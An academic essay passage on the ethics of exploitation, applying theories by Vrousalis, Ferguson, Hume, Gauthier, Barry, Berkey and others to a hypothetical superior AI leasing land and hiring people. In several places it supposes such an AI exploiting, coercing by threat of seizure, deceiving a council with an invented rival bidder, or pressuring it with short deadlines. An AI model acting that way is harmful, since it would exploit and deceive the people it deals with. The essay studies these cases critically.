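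Arneson thinks using power over someone can even make an outcome fairer. In his example, a husband with a job makes his unemployed wife watch horror films. Later she has the job and he has no steady income, and she makes him watch romantic comedies. Arneson thinks her hard bargaining makes the outcome fairer overall. Vrousalis compares this to a couple who take turns being each other's slave. That comparison seems too harsh for a dispute about films, and Vrousalis has to imagine threats of beating or enslavement to make it work. If a town had overcharged an AI, and the AI then used its position to insist on a fair rent, the AI would be more like the wife than a slave owner.

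On Vrousalis's view, the verdict on the $600 million depends on why the town accepts. If it signs because the rent will pay for schools, the AI's power may play no part. If it signs because it fears what the AI would do otherwise, the AI dominates it. The AI also gains $410 million a year from the lease, so in the second case it enriches itself through domination, and the lease is exploitative despite the rent. (Vrousalis requires an unequal exchange of labour only for work and similar relationships. He accepts that buying someone's kidney can be exploitative without it.)

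Vrousalis discusses a billionaire who offers someone on the median wage $1 million for sex. At about $70 for an hour of average American labour, the money represents some 14,000 hours, while Vrousalis counts the sex as eight hours. The billionaire gives more labour than he receives, so he may dominate the other person without exploiting them, unless the money itself came from exploiting others. Similarly, an AI that overpaid its workers could dominate them without exploiting them. This leaves open whether it is bad to depend on a benevolent power.

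The labour test is hard to apply when one side works a thousand times faster. The cook who sells meals to an AI gives an hour of labour for each and gets back at most 36 seconds of the AI's time, so in actual time the AI always receives more labour than it gives. But the designs she gets would take a person more than an hour to make, so in human hours the AI always gives more than it receives. Under the test, either every price is exploitative or none is, depending on which measure is used. Vrousalis also suggests measuring effort relative to talent, but it isn't clear that an AI makes an effort.

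Vrousalis would still count a deal as exploitation if the exploiter later gave away the gains. A kindly capitalist who gives all her profits to charity is still under competitive pressure to get as much work as she can from her employees. An AI that paid towns as little as possible and then donated the proceeds to them would be in the same position.

### What people call exploitation

Both sides in this dispute appeal to judgments about whether particular cases seem exploitative. For *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues surveyed about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to see how far other people share such judgments. Participants rated short stories about making, buying and selling mugs.

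*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022) sets out the design of a study in which philosophers and members of the public rated stories from 0 ("not at all exploitative") to 100 ("maximally exploitative"). The 31 stories differed mainly in whether one side gained more and whether one side had power over the other. Some also mentioned bad luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect or an unjust source of power. Everyone rated the same two control stories first and then eight more chosen at random, and philosophers could go on to rate another ten. The researchers recruited philosophers through blogs, a mailing list and emails to leading departments, and the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

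They collected over 23,000 ratings. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of people chose "not at all exploitative". Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ratings rose further if the power came from an injustice, while disrespect and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers put slightly more weight on power and the public put slightly more on unequal gains and disrespect.

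If this is how people use the word, neither Arneson's account nor Vrousalis's captures its full meaning. The results better fit mixed accounts, such as Gilabert's in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, on which exploiters use their greater power to get others to benefit them more than those others ought to. A rent of $11 million from a sole bidder involves both unequal power and excessive benefit, while a rent of $600 million involves only unequal power.

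The evidence against Arneson is weaker than it looks. People who read that a seller has a monopoly may suspect the price is unfair even if the story gives both sides the same gain. Their ratings would then reflect a belief about the terms as well as a dislike of power.

A survey also shows how people apply a word, and they could all be wrong about what is unjust. Other judgments about power conflict with the survey's results. The Psychologist describes experiments by Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) in which people thought it morally appropriate for a businessman with more potential partners to put less effort into a deal for the same benefits. Counting how many people share each intuition won't settle which one to trust. None of the mug stories varied how intelligent the two sides were, so applying their results to superior AI is a guess.

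*The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that people on the left and right also agree about what exploitation is, and calls this a vindication of the left's critique of economic relations. That goes too far, because a libertarian and a socialist can agree that exploitation is the unjust use of power for unequal gain and still disagree about whether an ordinary job fits that definition.

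### What an exploiter has to know

If every unfair deal is exploitation, nearly everyone is an exploiter. Ferguson often commutes by bus, and supposes that a return ticket costs $5. The trip is worth more to him on days when he has a class to teach or the weather is bad, so a fair division of the gains would need a different price each day. Since the price stays the same, most trips are unfair either to him or to the bus company. Nobody knows which trips are unfair to whom, so it would be silly to blame anyone.

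Ferguson therefore adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. A exploits B only if A gains unfairly from B and A either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. He arrives at this wording by finding counterexamples to stricter ones:

- Requiring A to intend an unfair gain would excuse a company that opens a shop for strategic reasons and merely foresees that it will underpay the staff.
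- Requiring A to know that the deal is unfair would excuse a seller who charges $151 for an apple on a Tuesday and believes this is unfair only because odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays. The belief is true, but the reason is too foolish for it to count as knowledge.
- Requiring A to believe that the deal is unfair would excuse someone who agrees with Vrousalis, and who thinks he is exploiting his workers by dominating them at a fair wage, when the wage is in fact unfair.

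The clause about culpable ignorance covers slaveholders who believed in a natural hierarchy of races and should have known better. Ferguson accepts the awkward consequence that a slave owner who honestly looked into the matter and found only propaganda would not be an exploiter, though the slave would still suffer the unfairness and all the other wrongs of slavery. Ferguson thinks such owners must have been extremely rare.

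Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, takes the opposite view. In his example, a poor man has to sell his expensive coat to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and Vrousalis says the buyer exploits him without knowing it. This fits poorly with the 2019 paper, which describes the exploiter in the pit case as culpably using her power. Ferguson's view has changed too. In *Exploitation's grounding problem* (2025), Ferguson denies that unfair distribution explains the wrong of exploitation, with an argument based on consent.

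A superior AI that could estimate what the site was worth to both sides would know who was getting most of the gain, so it would lack the bus passenger's excuse. It could also predict that people would call a rent of $11 million unfair. But it could predict this without believing that charging the rent was wrong, just as an anthropologist can predict what will break a taboo without sharing it. Ferguson's condition requires that belief, or a culpable failure to form it.

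Whether the AI meets the condition therefore depends on what kind of mind it has. An AI with moral beliefs that guide its actions could meet it, either by believing that it was wronging the town or by failing to ask whether it was, when it could easily have done so. An AI incapable of moral belief could not meet it, because negligence is a fault only in someone who could have done better. On Ferguson's account, such an AI might pay the town an unfair rent without exploiting it.

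This might tempt developers to build AIs that never think about fairness. Ferguson argues that keeping oneself ignorant is usually negligent. When a developer keeps an AI ignorant, the developer is the negligent one.

### Where the blame would fall

If a firm owns the AI, the firm is the obvious party to blame. Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, consider someone who makes an exploitative deal on another person's behalf, perhaps under orders or in innocent ignorance. The exploiter is the person they act for. An AI without moral beliefs would be a stand-in of this kind. A firm that told it to lease land as cheaply as possible could not excuse itself by saying that nobody at the firm chose the $11 million figure.

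The position of shareholders is less clear. Malmqvist and Szigeti describe an elderly man who hires a newly arrived migrant woman to do his housework. She has no better way to earn a living, and he pays her much less than other providers charge. His adult son plays a different part in each of three versions of the story.

| The son | His responsibility | A similar investor in the AI's owner |
|---|---|---|
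| Gets some of the savings as a surprise gift and doesn't know where the money came from | Innocent beneficiary | Someone whose pension fund holds the shares |
| Keeps asking for money and tells his father to cut his costs, no matter how | Culpable contributor | An investor who demands higher profits and doesn't ask how |
| Suggests hiring the woman, interprets for his father and enjoys her cooking | Exploits her jointly with his father | A major shareholder who helps choose the town and negotiate the lease |

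The second son is to blame, but Malmqvist and Szigeti argue that he is not an exploiter, because he neither sets the woman's wage nor has the power to dismiss her. They add that the first son arguably has a duty to help put things right once he learns where the money came from. A pension saver could likewise owe the town something without having done anything wrong.

If the AI owned itself, there would be no owner or shareholders to blame. The people who created and released it might be at fault for setting loose a ruthless trader, but that is a different offence from making a particular unfair deal. If they could not have foreseen how it would behave, and the AI had no moral beliefs, nobody would be to blame.

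Blaming a whole group raises a similar difficulty. AIs as a group might exploit humans as a group by Roemer's test, which compares how each group would fare with an equal share of property. But Ferguson points out that we can blame a group only if it acts as a single agent. A thousand competing AIs would not meet that condition, though a thousand copies of one AI might if they bid together.

The rent would not become fair just because no one was to blame. Ferguson insists that exploitation remains unfair even when the exploiter's state of mind excuses him, and the town would be just as short of money. A legislature could set a minimum rent or tax the AI's profits without finding anyone at fault.

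### Hume's creatures of inferior strength

Calling the rent unfair assumes that a superior AI could owe people fairness. The philosopher David Hume gave a reason to doubt this in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among humans that was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us. They could hold property only as long as we let them.

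This follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. By justice he mainly meant the rules of property and promises, which he thought people keep because everyone does better with them. The rules would be pointless if everything were abundant, and they would collapse in a desperate famine. They also depend on the parties being equal enough for each to need the other's restraint, because a side with nothing to fear gains nothing by restraining itself.

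Hume was thinking of humans as the stronger species. If a superior AI were the stronger party, the town would hold its land only by the AI's permission. Leaving the residents to starve would then be inhumane, but paying them $11 million instead of $510 million would not be unjust, because fairness in trade would be a courtesy that the AI did not owe them.

Hume's argument applies only to creatures incapable of all resistance. That excludes people who can go to court, refuse to work or shut down a data centre, as well as people facing the moderately powerful AIs that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. Hume also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that they were dealing with creatures this powerless, and to abandon justice and even humanity. His example should make the stronger side cautious about dismissing the weaker side's claims, because it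 gains from ignoring them and is therefore a poor judge of whether they exist.

### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the terms of a bargain that rational, self-interested people would accept because each does better with the rules than without them. He thought it was also rational to keep these rules, because people cooperate with those they expect to keep their word.

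Under Gauthier's theory, a weaker party that has something to sell can do well. For two parties, his rule for dividing gains gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For a town that depends on its site for its whole income, that result was a rent of about $285 million. An AI that needed the town's agreement would therefore owe it far more than $11 million.

The result changes if the AI can seize the site. Suppose seizure would leave the town with nothing and cost the AI a certain amount each year in guards and legal trouble. Any rent below that amount is then better for the AI than seizure, and any rent above zero is better for the town. If both sides value money linearly, splitting the gain from avoiding seizure equally sets the rent at half the yearly cost of seizure.

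| Yearly cost to the AI of seizing the site | Rent |
|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 million |
| $22 million | $11 million |
| $2 million | $1 million |

If the AI could take the land for $22 million a year, the original offer of $11 million would be an equal split. If seizure cost less than $20 million, the rent under an equal split would be less than the $10 million the land was already worth to the town. The town would then be paying for protection, which is coercion and not mutually advantageous exploitation.

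Gauthier tries to exclude such threats by holding that nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off. He supports this with a story in which masters give up their whips, hoping that their slaves will keep serving them willingly, without the effort of coercing them. Once free, the slaves see no reason to honour a bargain that reflects their former slavery. Masters who want willing cooperation therefore have to offer terms that free people would accept.

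On this account, an AI has a reason to bargain fairly only if it needs willing cooperation. An AI that could monitor its workers at almost no cost, or replace them with machines, could do without that cooperation. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. People with nothing to offer a superior AI would also fall outside it.

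Gauthier and some other philosophers hold a related view that exploitation is a kind of parasitism, in which people who don't work live off those who do. Vrousalis objects that sick and disabled people who depend on redistribution would then be exploiting taxpayers. The view also implies that if AIs that owned themselves did all the work and humans lived on a tax on the AIs' income, humans rather than AIs would be the exploiters.

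### Barry's alternative

The British political philosopher Brian Barry rejected mutual advantage as a theory of justice. One of his arguments explains what is wrong with the theory, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites that argument in support of Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose two self-interested sides hire an arbitrator. Each will reject anyone whose ruling it expects to be worse for it than direct bargaining, so they can agree only on someone who will roughly reproduce the bargained outcome. The ruling then only makes the existing balance of power official. If the AI can seize the site for $22 million a year, the arbitrator will award the town $11 million.

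Barry thought it perverse for justice to stop applying when one side is very strong, since that is when the weak need it most. He also argued that a settlement based on power is unstable, because each shift in power gives the side that gained a reason to renegotiate. An AI that kept improving would always have such a reason.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry defended a different test, which owes much to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under this test, rules are just if nobody could reasonably reject them, assuming that everyone wants terms the others can accept and nobody may use greater strength to extract concessions. The town could reasonably reject a rule that let a buyer keep 99.9% of the gain only because it was the sole bidder. The AI could hardly object to a rule that cost it $29 million out of $999 million to provide housing, schools and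 medical care. The test doesn't set an exact rent, because reasonable people could disagree about whether to divide gains equally or by need.

Barry's theory has more trouble explaining why the AI would comply. Hume and Gauthier appeal to self-interest, which almost any agent with goals has. Barry relies on a desire to act in ways one can justify to others. Many people have that desire, but a superior AI might not. Some philosophers would say that an AI without it still has a duty to be fair but would ignore it, while others would say that a being with no such motive has no duties at all.

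Because a superior AI doesn't exist yet, this is partly a practical problem. Hume and Gauthier took the motives of the stronger side as given, whereas developers can try to build an AI that is motivated to justify its conduct to people. If developers fail, people will have to rely on what they can withhold or defend.

Barry's test would also limit what people could demand. If AIs turned out to have interests, they too could reject unreasonable terms, such as working without pay for an owner who may delete them.

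## Whether a deal that benefits a consenting party can wrong her

Suppose that a superior AI can owe people fairness, and that a fair rent for the town's site would be $100 million a year. If critics say that the AI wrongs the town by paying only $11 million, it could reply that it was free to make no offer, which would have left the town worse off.

### The non-worseness claim

Wertheimer called this defence the non-worseness claim. It holds that a consensual deal that benefits both sides and harms no one else cannot be morally worse than a permissible refusal to deal. Wertheimer put the claim in the mouth of an imaginary exploiter, and Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out that Wertheimer himself rejected it. Applied to the town, the argument has three premises:

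1. The AI may decline to deal with the town.
2. The unfair lease is better for the town than no lease, and worse for no one.
3. An act that is better for someone than a permissible act, and worse for no one, is itself permissible.

It follows that the unfair lease is permissible.

*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates 2022) illustrates the argument's appeal with two imaginary electronics firms. One makes its products in Chinese sweatshops and the other in highly automated factories in California. People condemn the first firm and praise the second, although only the first has done anything for poor workers. An AI that met all its needs with machines on its own land would be like the second firm. *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (Berkey 2021) quotes Richard Arneson in support. Arneson calls a morality perverse if it tells people to act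 in a way that leaves everyone affected worse off.

Critics of the lease could compromise by saying that it is wrong but still better than no lease. This leads to what Ferguson calls the paradox of exploitation. If offering no lease is even worse than offering a wrongful one, it seems that offering no lease must be wrong too. The AI would then have a duty to make every mutually beneficial deal, and by the same reasoning a shopper would have a duty to buy from every stall that sold something she would enjoy. Hardly anyone believes that. The ways out are to deny one of the three premises or to accept that the lease is permissible.

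### Whether the AI may refuse to deal

Refusing to trade is sometimes plainly wrong. In one of Berkey's cases, A has a single dose of a drug that cost $10, and B will die without it. A demands 90% of everything B earns for the rest of her life. A cannot justify this demand by saying that the deal is better for B than no deal, because A had no right to let her die. The same applies to an AI that holds the only cure for a fatal disease and can supply it cheaply.

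The philosopher Joe Horton extends this thought to employers. As Kates reports, Horton's principle is that you ought to spare someone significant harm if you can do so without making yourself or others worse off or breaking any other moral rule. A firm that profits from hiring poor workers can raise their pay until that profit is gone and be no worse off than if it had not hired them. The town that needs $40 million a year for decent housing, schools and medical care is in a similar position to those workers. If the AI paid that much in rent, it would still gain $970 million a year. So if the shortage does the residents significant harm, under Horton's principle it would be wrong for the AI to simply walk away from the deal.

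Like the basic-needs standard, Horton's principle doesn't help a town that is already comfortable. It is also demanding, because it applies to everyone who could make a profitable deal with someone in need, including those who have never thought of doing so.

Berkey's own attack on the first premise begins by changing the drug case so that ten people need the single dose. A sells it to B for 90% of her future income, and the other nine die. A was free to refuse B, since he could have given the dose to any of the others, yet he still exploits her. So a right to refuse one particular person does not make every beneficial deal with her permissible.

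Berkey infers that the exploiter fails in a duty to the whole group. A owed it to the ten to sell one of them the dose at a reasonable price, but provided only part of that benefit. The nine who died have complaints at least as strong as B's, though only B can complain of exploitation. Berkey therefore keeps a narrower version of the non-worseness claim. If A is permitted to refuse to deal with B, a consensual deal that benefits them both cannot wrong only B.

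Berkey supports this with the example of an American clothing company choosing a site for a factory. The company would follow local practice on wages and conditions, which would mean sweatshop conditions in the towns it is considering in China and Bangladesh.

| Possible site | Workers' well-being now | Workers' well-being if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| American town | 50 | 55 |
| Chinese town | 15 | 22 |
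| Bangladeshi town | 13 | 16 |

If the company chooses Bangladesh, most critics of sweatshops would say it wrongs the Bangladeshi workers and not the Chinese ones. Berkey finds this implausible, because the Bangladeshi workers gain 3 and the Chinese workers gain nothing. He thinks critics should instead give up the common belief that the company may choose the American town. He argues that large companies have a duty to benefit the global poor, because they have the means and typically profit from the injustices that keep people poor. The duty does not extend to actions that would seriously threaten a company's ability to compete.

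A superior AI would have more resources than any company today. If it leased a site from one of ten poor towns and did nothing for the other nine, Berkey's view would imply that the nine could complain at least as strongly as the town with the $11 million lease. The view seems right about who needs help most, but it does less to explain the leasing town's own complaint that the AI made $999 million a year from its land and gave it $1 million of the gain.

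A further question is whether an AI trader, as something people made, has a right to withhold trade at all. If a firm owns the AI, the right to refuse belongs to the firm. If the AI owns itself, people must have given it the legal right to hold property and make contracts, and they could have attached conditions. The law already requires some businesses, such as electricity suppliers, to serve the public on reasonable terms. An AI that had accepted a similar duty could not defend an unfair lease by saying that it had been free not to offer one.

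The moral right to refuse is harder to settle. A person's right to refuse work protects her control over her own life. An AI with no welfare may have no life of its own to protect, so its refusal would matter only as far as it served someone else's interests. If it does have welfare, its having been made by people is a weak reason to deny it the right, since parents do not gain a lifelong claim to trade with their children. Even then, a right to refuse labour would not automatically include a right to withhold a cure or a power station from people who suffer without it. The first premise is therefore less secure for a superior AI than for a shopper at a market stall, but it still seems true when the town is comfortable and the AI merely wants the town's land.

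### Whether nobody else loses

The second premise fails if the lease harms outsiders. The AI's operations might raise the price of electricity in the next valley. A cheap lease can also weaken other sellers' bargaining position. Suppose five towns have agreed not to lease for less than $100 million a year, and an AI needs all five sites. If one town breaks the agreement and accepts $11 million, the AI may hold out for the same terms from the others, and each could lose $89 million a year.

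Kates argues that a worker who accepts less than a fair wage makes it harder for others to insist on one. The damage is slight when employers are short of workers and serious when many people compete for few jobs. AIs that can copy themselves to fill vacancies would make the damage more serious by increasing competition for jobs, although competition from the copies might hold wages down whatever any one worker did.

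A deal can be wrong because it harms outsiders without wronging the party who accepted it. Ferguson illustrates this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who grows rich because fans willingly pay to watch him. His fortune might give him too much power over other people, but he does not wrong a fan by taking the price of a ticket. Likewise, a complaint about losses that appear only when many leases add up is different from the town's complaint about its own rent.

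### Better than doing nothing

In 2017, Horton described a rescue case that counts against the third premise. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. You may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and you may save both. But it would be wrong to save only one, since you could save the other without sacrificing anything more.

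Saving one child is better for that child than doing nothing, and it is worse only for you, who choose to bear the burden. If it is still wrong, then an act can be better than a permissible alternative without being permissible itself, because its permissibility also depends on what else you could have done.

The lease differs from the rescue because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice, whereas a fair rent would cost the AI another $89 million a year. A defender could narrow the third premise to say that an improvement on a permissible act is permissible unless you could have done better without further sacrifice. Saving only one child would then be wrong, but the $11 million lease would still be permissible. Critics can reply that paying what you owe is not a sacrifice, just as returning a lost wallet is not a gift. But then they need to explain why the $89 million belongs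 to the town. Horton's case shows that the third premise is too simple, but it doesn't provide that explanation.

If it is wrong to save only one child but not wrong to save neither, should a person who will not save both save neither? Horton (2019) asks in *The Exploitation Problem* whether we should likewise leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. One answer is that someone willing to lose her arms has no excuse for leaving either child, so she must save both. Similarly, an AI willing to lease the site would have to lease it fairly, rather than exploit the other party or walk away.

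In 2016 Ferguson proposed a different solution, which keeps a weaker form of the non-worseness claim. As Faraci reports it, if several beneficial and consensual deals are possible, at least one of them must be morally better than no deal, but not all of them need be. For the town, this allows the ranking below:

1. A lease at the fair rent of $100 million.
2. No lease.
3. A lease at $11 million.

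This ranking removes the paradox. The unfair lease is wrong because the AI could have offered a fair one, while offering no lease is still permissible. Faraci objects that the ranking does not adequately account for the thought that an unfair benefit is better than fair poverty. A town that desperately needed another $1 million a year would not be consoled to hear that no lease ranked above an unfair one.

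### Different choices for different people

Faraci thinks the trouble comes from the word "worse", which can mean either that an outcome is worse or that an action is more wrong. Someone can therefore consistently say that the $11 million lease produces a better outcome than no lease but is the more wrongful choice. Faraci defends what he calls the Reasonable View, on which an employer may wrong a worker by paying an unfair wage, but outsiders should still not do anything that would cost the worker the job.

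The AI and outsiders have different options. The table applies Faraci's account of an employer to the lease, assuming that outsiders cannot persuade the AI to offer more.

| Outcome | Can the AI choose it? | Can outsiders bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| No lease | Yes | Yes, by blocking the deal |
| Lease at $11 million | Yes | Yes, by leaving the deal alone |
| Lease freely offered at $100 million | Yes | No |
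| Lease forced on the AI at $100 million | No | Yes, if they have the power |

Three rules are enough to support the Reasonable View. First, increasing other people's welfare is good but optional. Second, anyone who can divide a gain fairly must not divide it unfairly. Third, nobody may force a person to do something she may refuse to do. The AI breaks the second rule by offering $11 million. Outsiders would break the third by forcing it to lease, and if they blocked the deal, the town would lose the money.

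Faraci also shows that a theory that judges acts by their results can reach the same verdicts. Suppose that welfare, fairness and autonomy all count, with autonomy always coming first. If some available option is at least as good as every other in all three respects, fairness takes priority over welfare. If every option is worse than another in some respect, welfare takes priority. The AI could offer a fair lease, which is at least as good as its other options in all three respects, so its unfair offer is wrong. Outsiders have no such option, so they should let the town have its $1 million. Faraci admits that this weighting is ad hoc, but it does prove that the Reasonable View is consistent, which is its only purpose.

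The advice to outsiders assumes that they can only block the deal or compel it. A legal minimum rent might get the town fair terms without doing either, since the AI could still decline to lease.

### Duties that apply only to those who deal

The AI could still ask why dealing with the town should give it a new duty. Matt Zwolinski objects that it is unfair to demand more from someone who is already doing more than morality requires. Faraci illustrates the objection with a charity rule that would punish generosity, under which you may give nothing, but if you give anything, you must give 10% of your income.

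Faraci replies that the employer and the worker create a gain together, and that the employer is keeping too much of it rather than giving anything away. The extra duty comes from fairness, and it arises only once they have made a deal, because until then there is no gain to divide. The same reply would apply to an AI that described $11 million as help for the town.

Kates tries to show why part of the gain belongs to the weaker party. He compares two ways of making a cake. In the first, A bakes it alone and offers B a slice, and B cannot complain if the slice is small. In the second, A has the oven and ingredients but cannot bake, so he asks B to do it. A could have asked someone else, but once they have made the cake together, it belongs to both of them. Kates thinks defenders of sweatshops treat wages like slices of the first cake. Following the philosopher John Broome, he argues that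 fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A worker who gets less than her proportionate share has a complaint, even if she agreed to the wage and even if unemployed people would benefit more from the money.

The town seems to qualify, since it supplies the land and the AI supplies the operations, much as A supplies the oven and B the skill. But Kates's account protects buyers less, because he says that customers do not usually have a claim to goods they did not help to produce. On that view, a patient who overpaid an AI for a cure could not say that the AI had kept her share of something they made together, though she might have other grounds for complaint.

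Kates does not say how to measure the strength of a claim, and with a superior AI the choice of measure can greatly change the human share. If we count work or skill, that share could be tiny. Someone who did a thousandth of the work would have a claim to 0.1% of the gain, which is exactly what the town receives at $11 million. If we instead ask what each side could produce without the other, neither has an obvious claim to more than half, because the whole $1,000 million depends on both. But if the AI could use an equivalent site elsewhere, it would lose little without this town. Kates's account gives the town a reason to demand a share but does not settle whether $11 million is too little.

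Berkey (2020) replies to duties of this sort in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation*, arguing against Faraci that hiring a badly off person at an exploitative wage can be morally better than the alternatives. For example, an employer might have to choose between a desperate candidate at an unfair wage and a comfortable one at a fair wage. Need favours the desperate candidate, and fairness might too, if it is unfair for some people to be much worse off than others through no fault of their own.

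Kates accepts that need can outweigh the duty not to exploit, and says that one appeal to fairness concerns how well off people are in general, while the other concerns how partners divide what they produce. A sexist employer who rejects the best candidate treats her unfairly but does not exploit her, because they produce nothing together. This is a good but incomplete answer. An AI that leased from a poor town at $11 million instead of a rich town at $100 million might make the better choice of town and still owe the poor one a higher rent.

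The second reply, in Berkey's 2021 paper, is harder to answer. If only those who deal have the duty, a firm can avoid wrongdoing by refusing to deal with anyone poor, even when fair terms would cost it only slightly more. A firm accused of exploiting its workers could also dismiss them all and hire much better-off people elsewhere. If a duty to keep its existing workers prevented this, it would also prevent the firm from replacing comfortable workers with poorer ones who would do the job better. Berkey thinks neither result reflects a real concern for the poor.

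AI makes this problem worse, because machines might replace almost anyone. An AI that found it slightly expensive to treat its human workers fairly could replace them all without breaching its duty of fairness. The objection is compatible with a duty of fairness within a deal, but it shows that such a duty protects people only as long as the stronger side wants something from them. People the stronger side no longer needs must rely on a duty to help or on public support.

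### Ferguson's argument from consent

Ferguson now argues that exploitation is often permissible for a reason that does not depend on the non-worseness claim. He assumes that unfair terms ordinarily wrong the party who gets them. But valid consent can make otherwise wrongful conduct permissible, as it does for punches in a boxing match, and Ferguson thinks it can do the same for an unfair price.

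Ferguson begins with two theories of rights. On the will theory, having a right means being able to demand or waive its enforcement, so anyone with a right to fair terms can waive it. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest. Its supporters might say that a town's interest in fair terms is so important that the town cannot waive its right to them. Ferguson answers that the town has an even greater interest in not being left without a deal. If its interests supported an unwaivable right to a fair lease, they should also support a right to a lease, which hardly anyone thinks the town has.

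Ferguson also argues that since adults can consent to buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, it would be strange if they could not consent to unfair deals that leave them better off. Adults can give things away too. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and considered selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. He asks why, if he could accept $75 or nothing, he could not accept an unfair price in between.

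One answer is that a generous seller does not want more than $20, while an exploited seller does. Ferguson replies that two sales could then have the same terms and the same consent, yet only one buyer would wrong the seller, because of a wish that buyer might not know about. This reply is weaker against a superior AI, which would probably know that the town was hoping for more. Treating a gift differently from a concession is also not very strange, since a person who gives away a watch gets what she wants, while the town accepts $11 million only because it cannot get more.

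The argument about interests also leaves out how the power to waive a right affects the offers people receive, because it compares only the outcomes of a single deal. Suppose the AI would pay up to $100 million for the site. It has no reason to offer more than $11 million if the town can waive its right to a fair rent, but the town gets $100 million if it cannot. An interest theorist can therefore say that losing the power to waive a right sometimes serves the town's interests, as a minimum wage may serve a worker's. This answer does not work for every deal, because the town loses its $1 million if the AI would walk away rather than pay the fair rent.

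Faraci quotes a similar, earlier argument by two defenders of sweatshops, Benjamin Powell and Zwolinski, that workers may waive a duty of fairness when the employer would not hire them otherwise. Faraci compares this to a debt. If you owe someone $100 and offer $50, and she takes it because she has no way of getting more, you still owe her the rest. But a debtor owes the full $100 whether or not they reach an agreement, whereas the AI owes the town a fair rent only if it takes the lease. Faraci's example shows that accepting less is not always a waiver, but it doesn't prove that the town's acceptance isn't one.

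### When consent is not valid

If Ferguson is right, an exploiter does wrong only when the other party's consent is invalid. He considers three main things that could invalidate consent.

**Fraud.** A worker has not validly consented to a job she would have refused if the employer had told the truth. Likewise, the council's consent would be invalid if an AI had invented a rival town willing to accept $10 million. Ferguson says the main wrong is the deceit. The deceit also lets the deceiver get away with unfair terms.

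High stakes and a short deadline can make people choose badly. Ferguson imagines a new PhD with two job offers and a few weeks to decide, which is stressful but leaves her consent intact. If one department demanded an instant answer, her consent might be invalid. An AI could put a council under similar pressure by sending it a thousand-page lease offer that expired in an hour. But people can be desperate without being rushed, and a very poor worker may know exactly how much better a sweatshop job is than her other options.

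Ferguson follows Nozick in holding that a threat is coercive when the threatened act is impermissible. Threatening to leave a drowning person unless she pays a fortune is coercive, because leaving her would be wrong. But an AI that threatens not to lease a site from a comfortable town does not coerce the town if it has no duty to lease the site.

Ferguson considers coercion the most promising of the three explanations for why exploitation is wrong, but this explanation brings back the first premise of the non-worseness argument, because whether the AI's threat to walk away invalidates the town's consent depends on whether the AI is permitted to walk away. It also awkwardly implies that someone who ignores a person in a pit behaves worse than someone who charges her an extortionate price for a rope, since the first leaves her there and the second only threatens to.

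Ferguson argues that unfairness alone does not invalidate consent. He describes a tenured academic who takes an underpaid second job to pay for camera equipment. She has a good salary, understands the offer and is under no pressure, so the low pay does not make her choice less her own. Ferguson allows that consent may be valid to different degrees, so that a threat to flick someone's ear undermines it only slightly. But he thinks consent that is valid enough removes the wrong.

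On this view, an AI that explained its $11 million offer honestly to a comfortable town, and gave the council time to think, would treat the town unfairly without wronging it. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues instead that victims can claim redress even though they benefited and consented. Ferguson's conclusion is most convincing when the weaker party could easily have refused, as the academic could. The harder it is for a town to refuse, the more likely the AI is to have some duty to help it, and the less the town's agreement can excuse.

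### Double binds

In *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds*, Landström argues that looking for a defect in the worker's consent misses part of the problem. Landström uses the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's idea of an oppressive double bind, a choice in which a person helps to maintain her own oppression whatever she does. Hirji's example is an untenured professor who is the only woman and the only person of colour in a philosophy department. Students from underrepresented groups ask her for support. If she gives it, her research suffers and the department keeps placing extra burdens on people like her. If she refuses, the students get less help and the profession stays as it is. She is informed, rational and free to choose, but both options help to maintain her oppression.

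Landström thinks many people who consider sweatshop work face a double bind. Accepting the work confirms that employers can find workers on those terms, while refusing it leaves them in the poverty that made the terms attractive. Their consent may be genuine, but it does not show that anyone should have left them with that choice. Landström proposes that those who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to place its victims in double binds, if avoiding it would not burden them unreasonably. Paying a fair wage would be one way to comply.

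People could face double binds in dealing with AI. A designer might earn money by correcting an AI's work, knowing that her corrections will help it take her remaining customers. If she refuses, another designer will probably take the job, and she will lose both the fee and the customers. She could voluntarily agree to a clear contract and still have good reason to resent the choice she faced.

The comparison with sweatshops is less exact. The professor's refusal harms students who share her position, whereas a worker who turns down a sweatshop job mostly just stays poor. The job offer also adds to the worker's options, so it is not obvious that the employer created the bind. An employer could avoid putting anyone in a double bind by hiring nobody. Landström answers that the duty should operate alongside duties to benefit the poor, such as those Berkey defends. Employers then could not meet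 their duties by leaving, but the double bind cannot by itself explain why a beneficial offer is worse than no offer. It does explain why a worker's gratitude for the job is poor evidence that her employer has treated her well.

### Better terms that people cannot see
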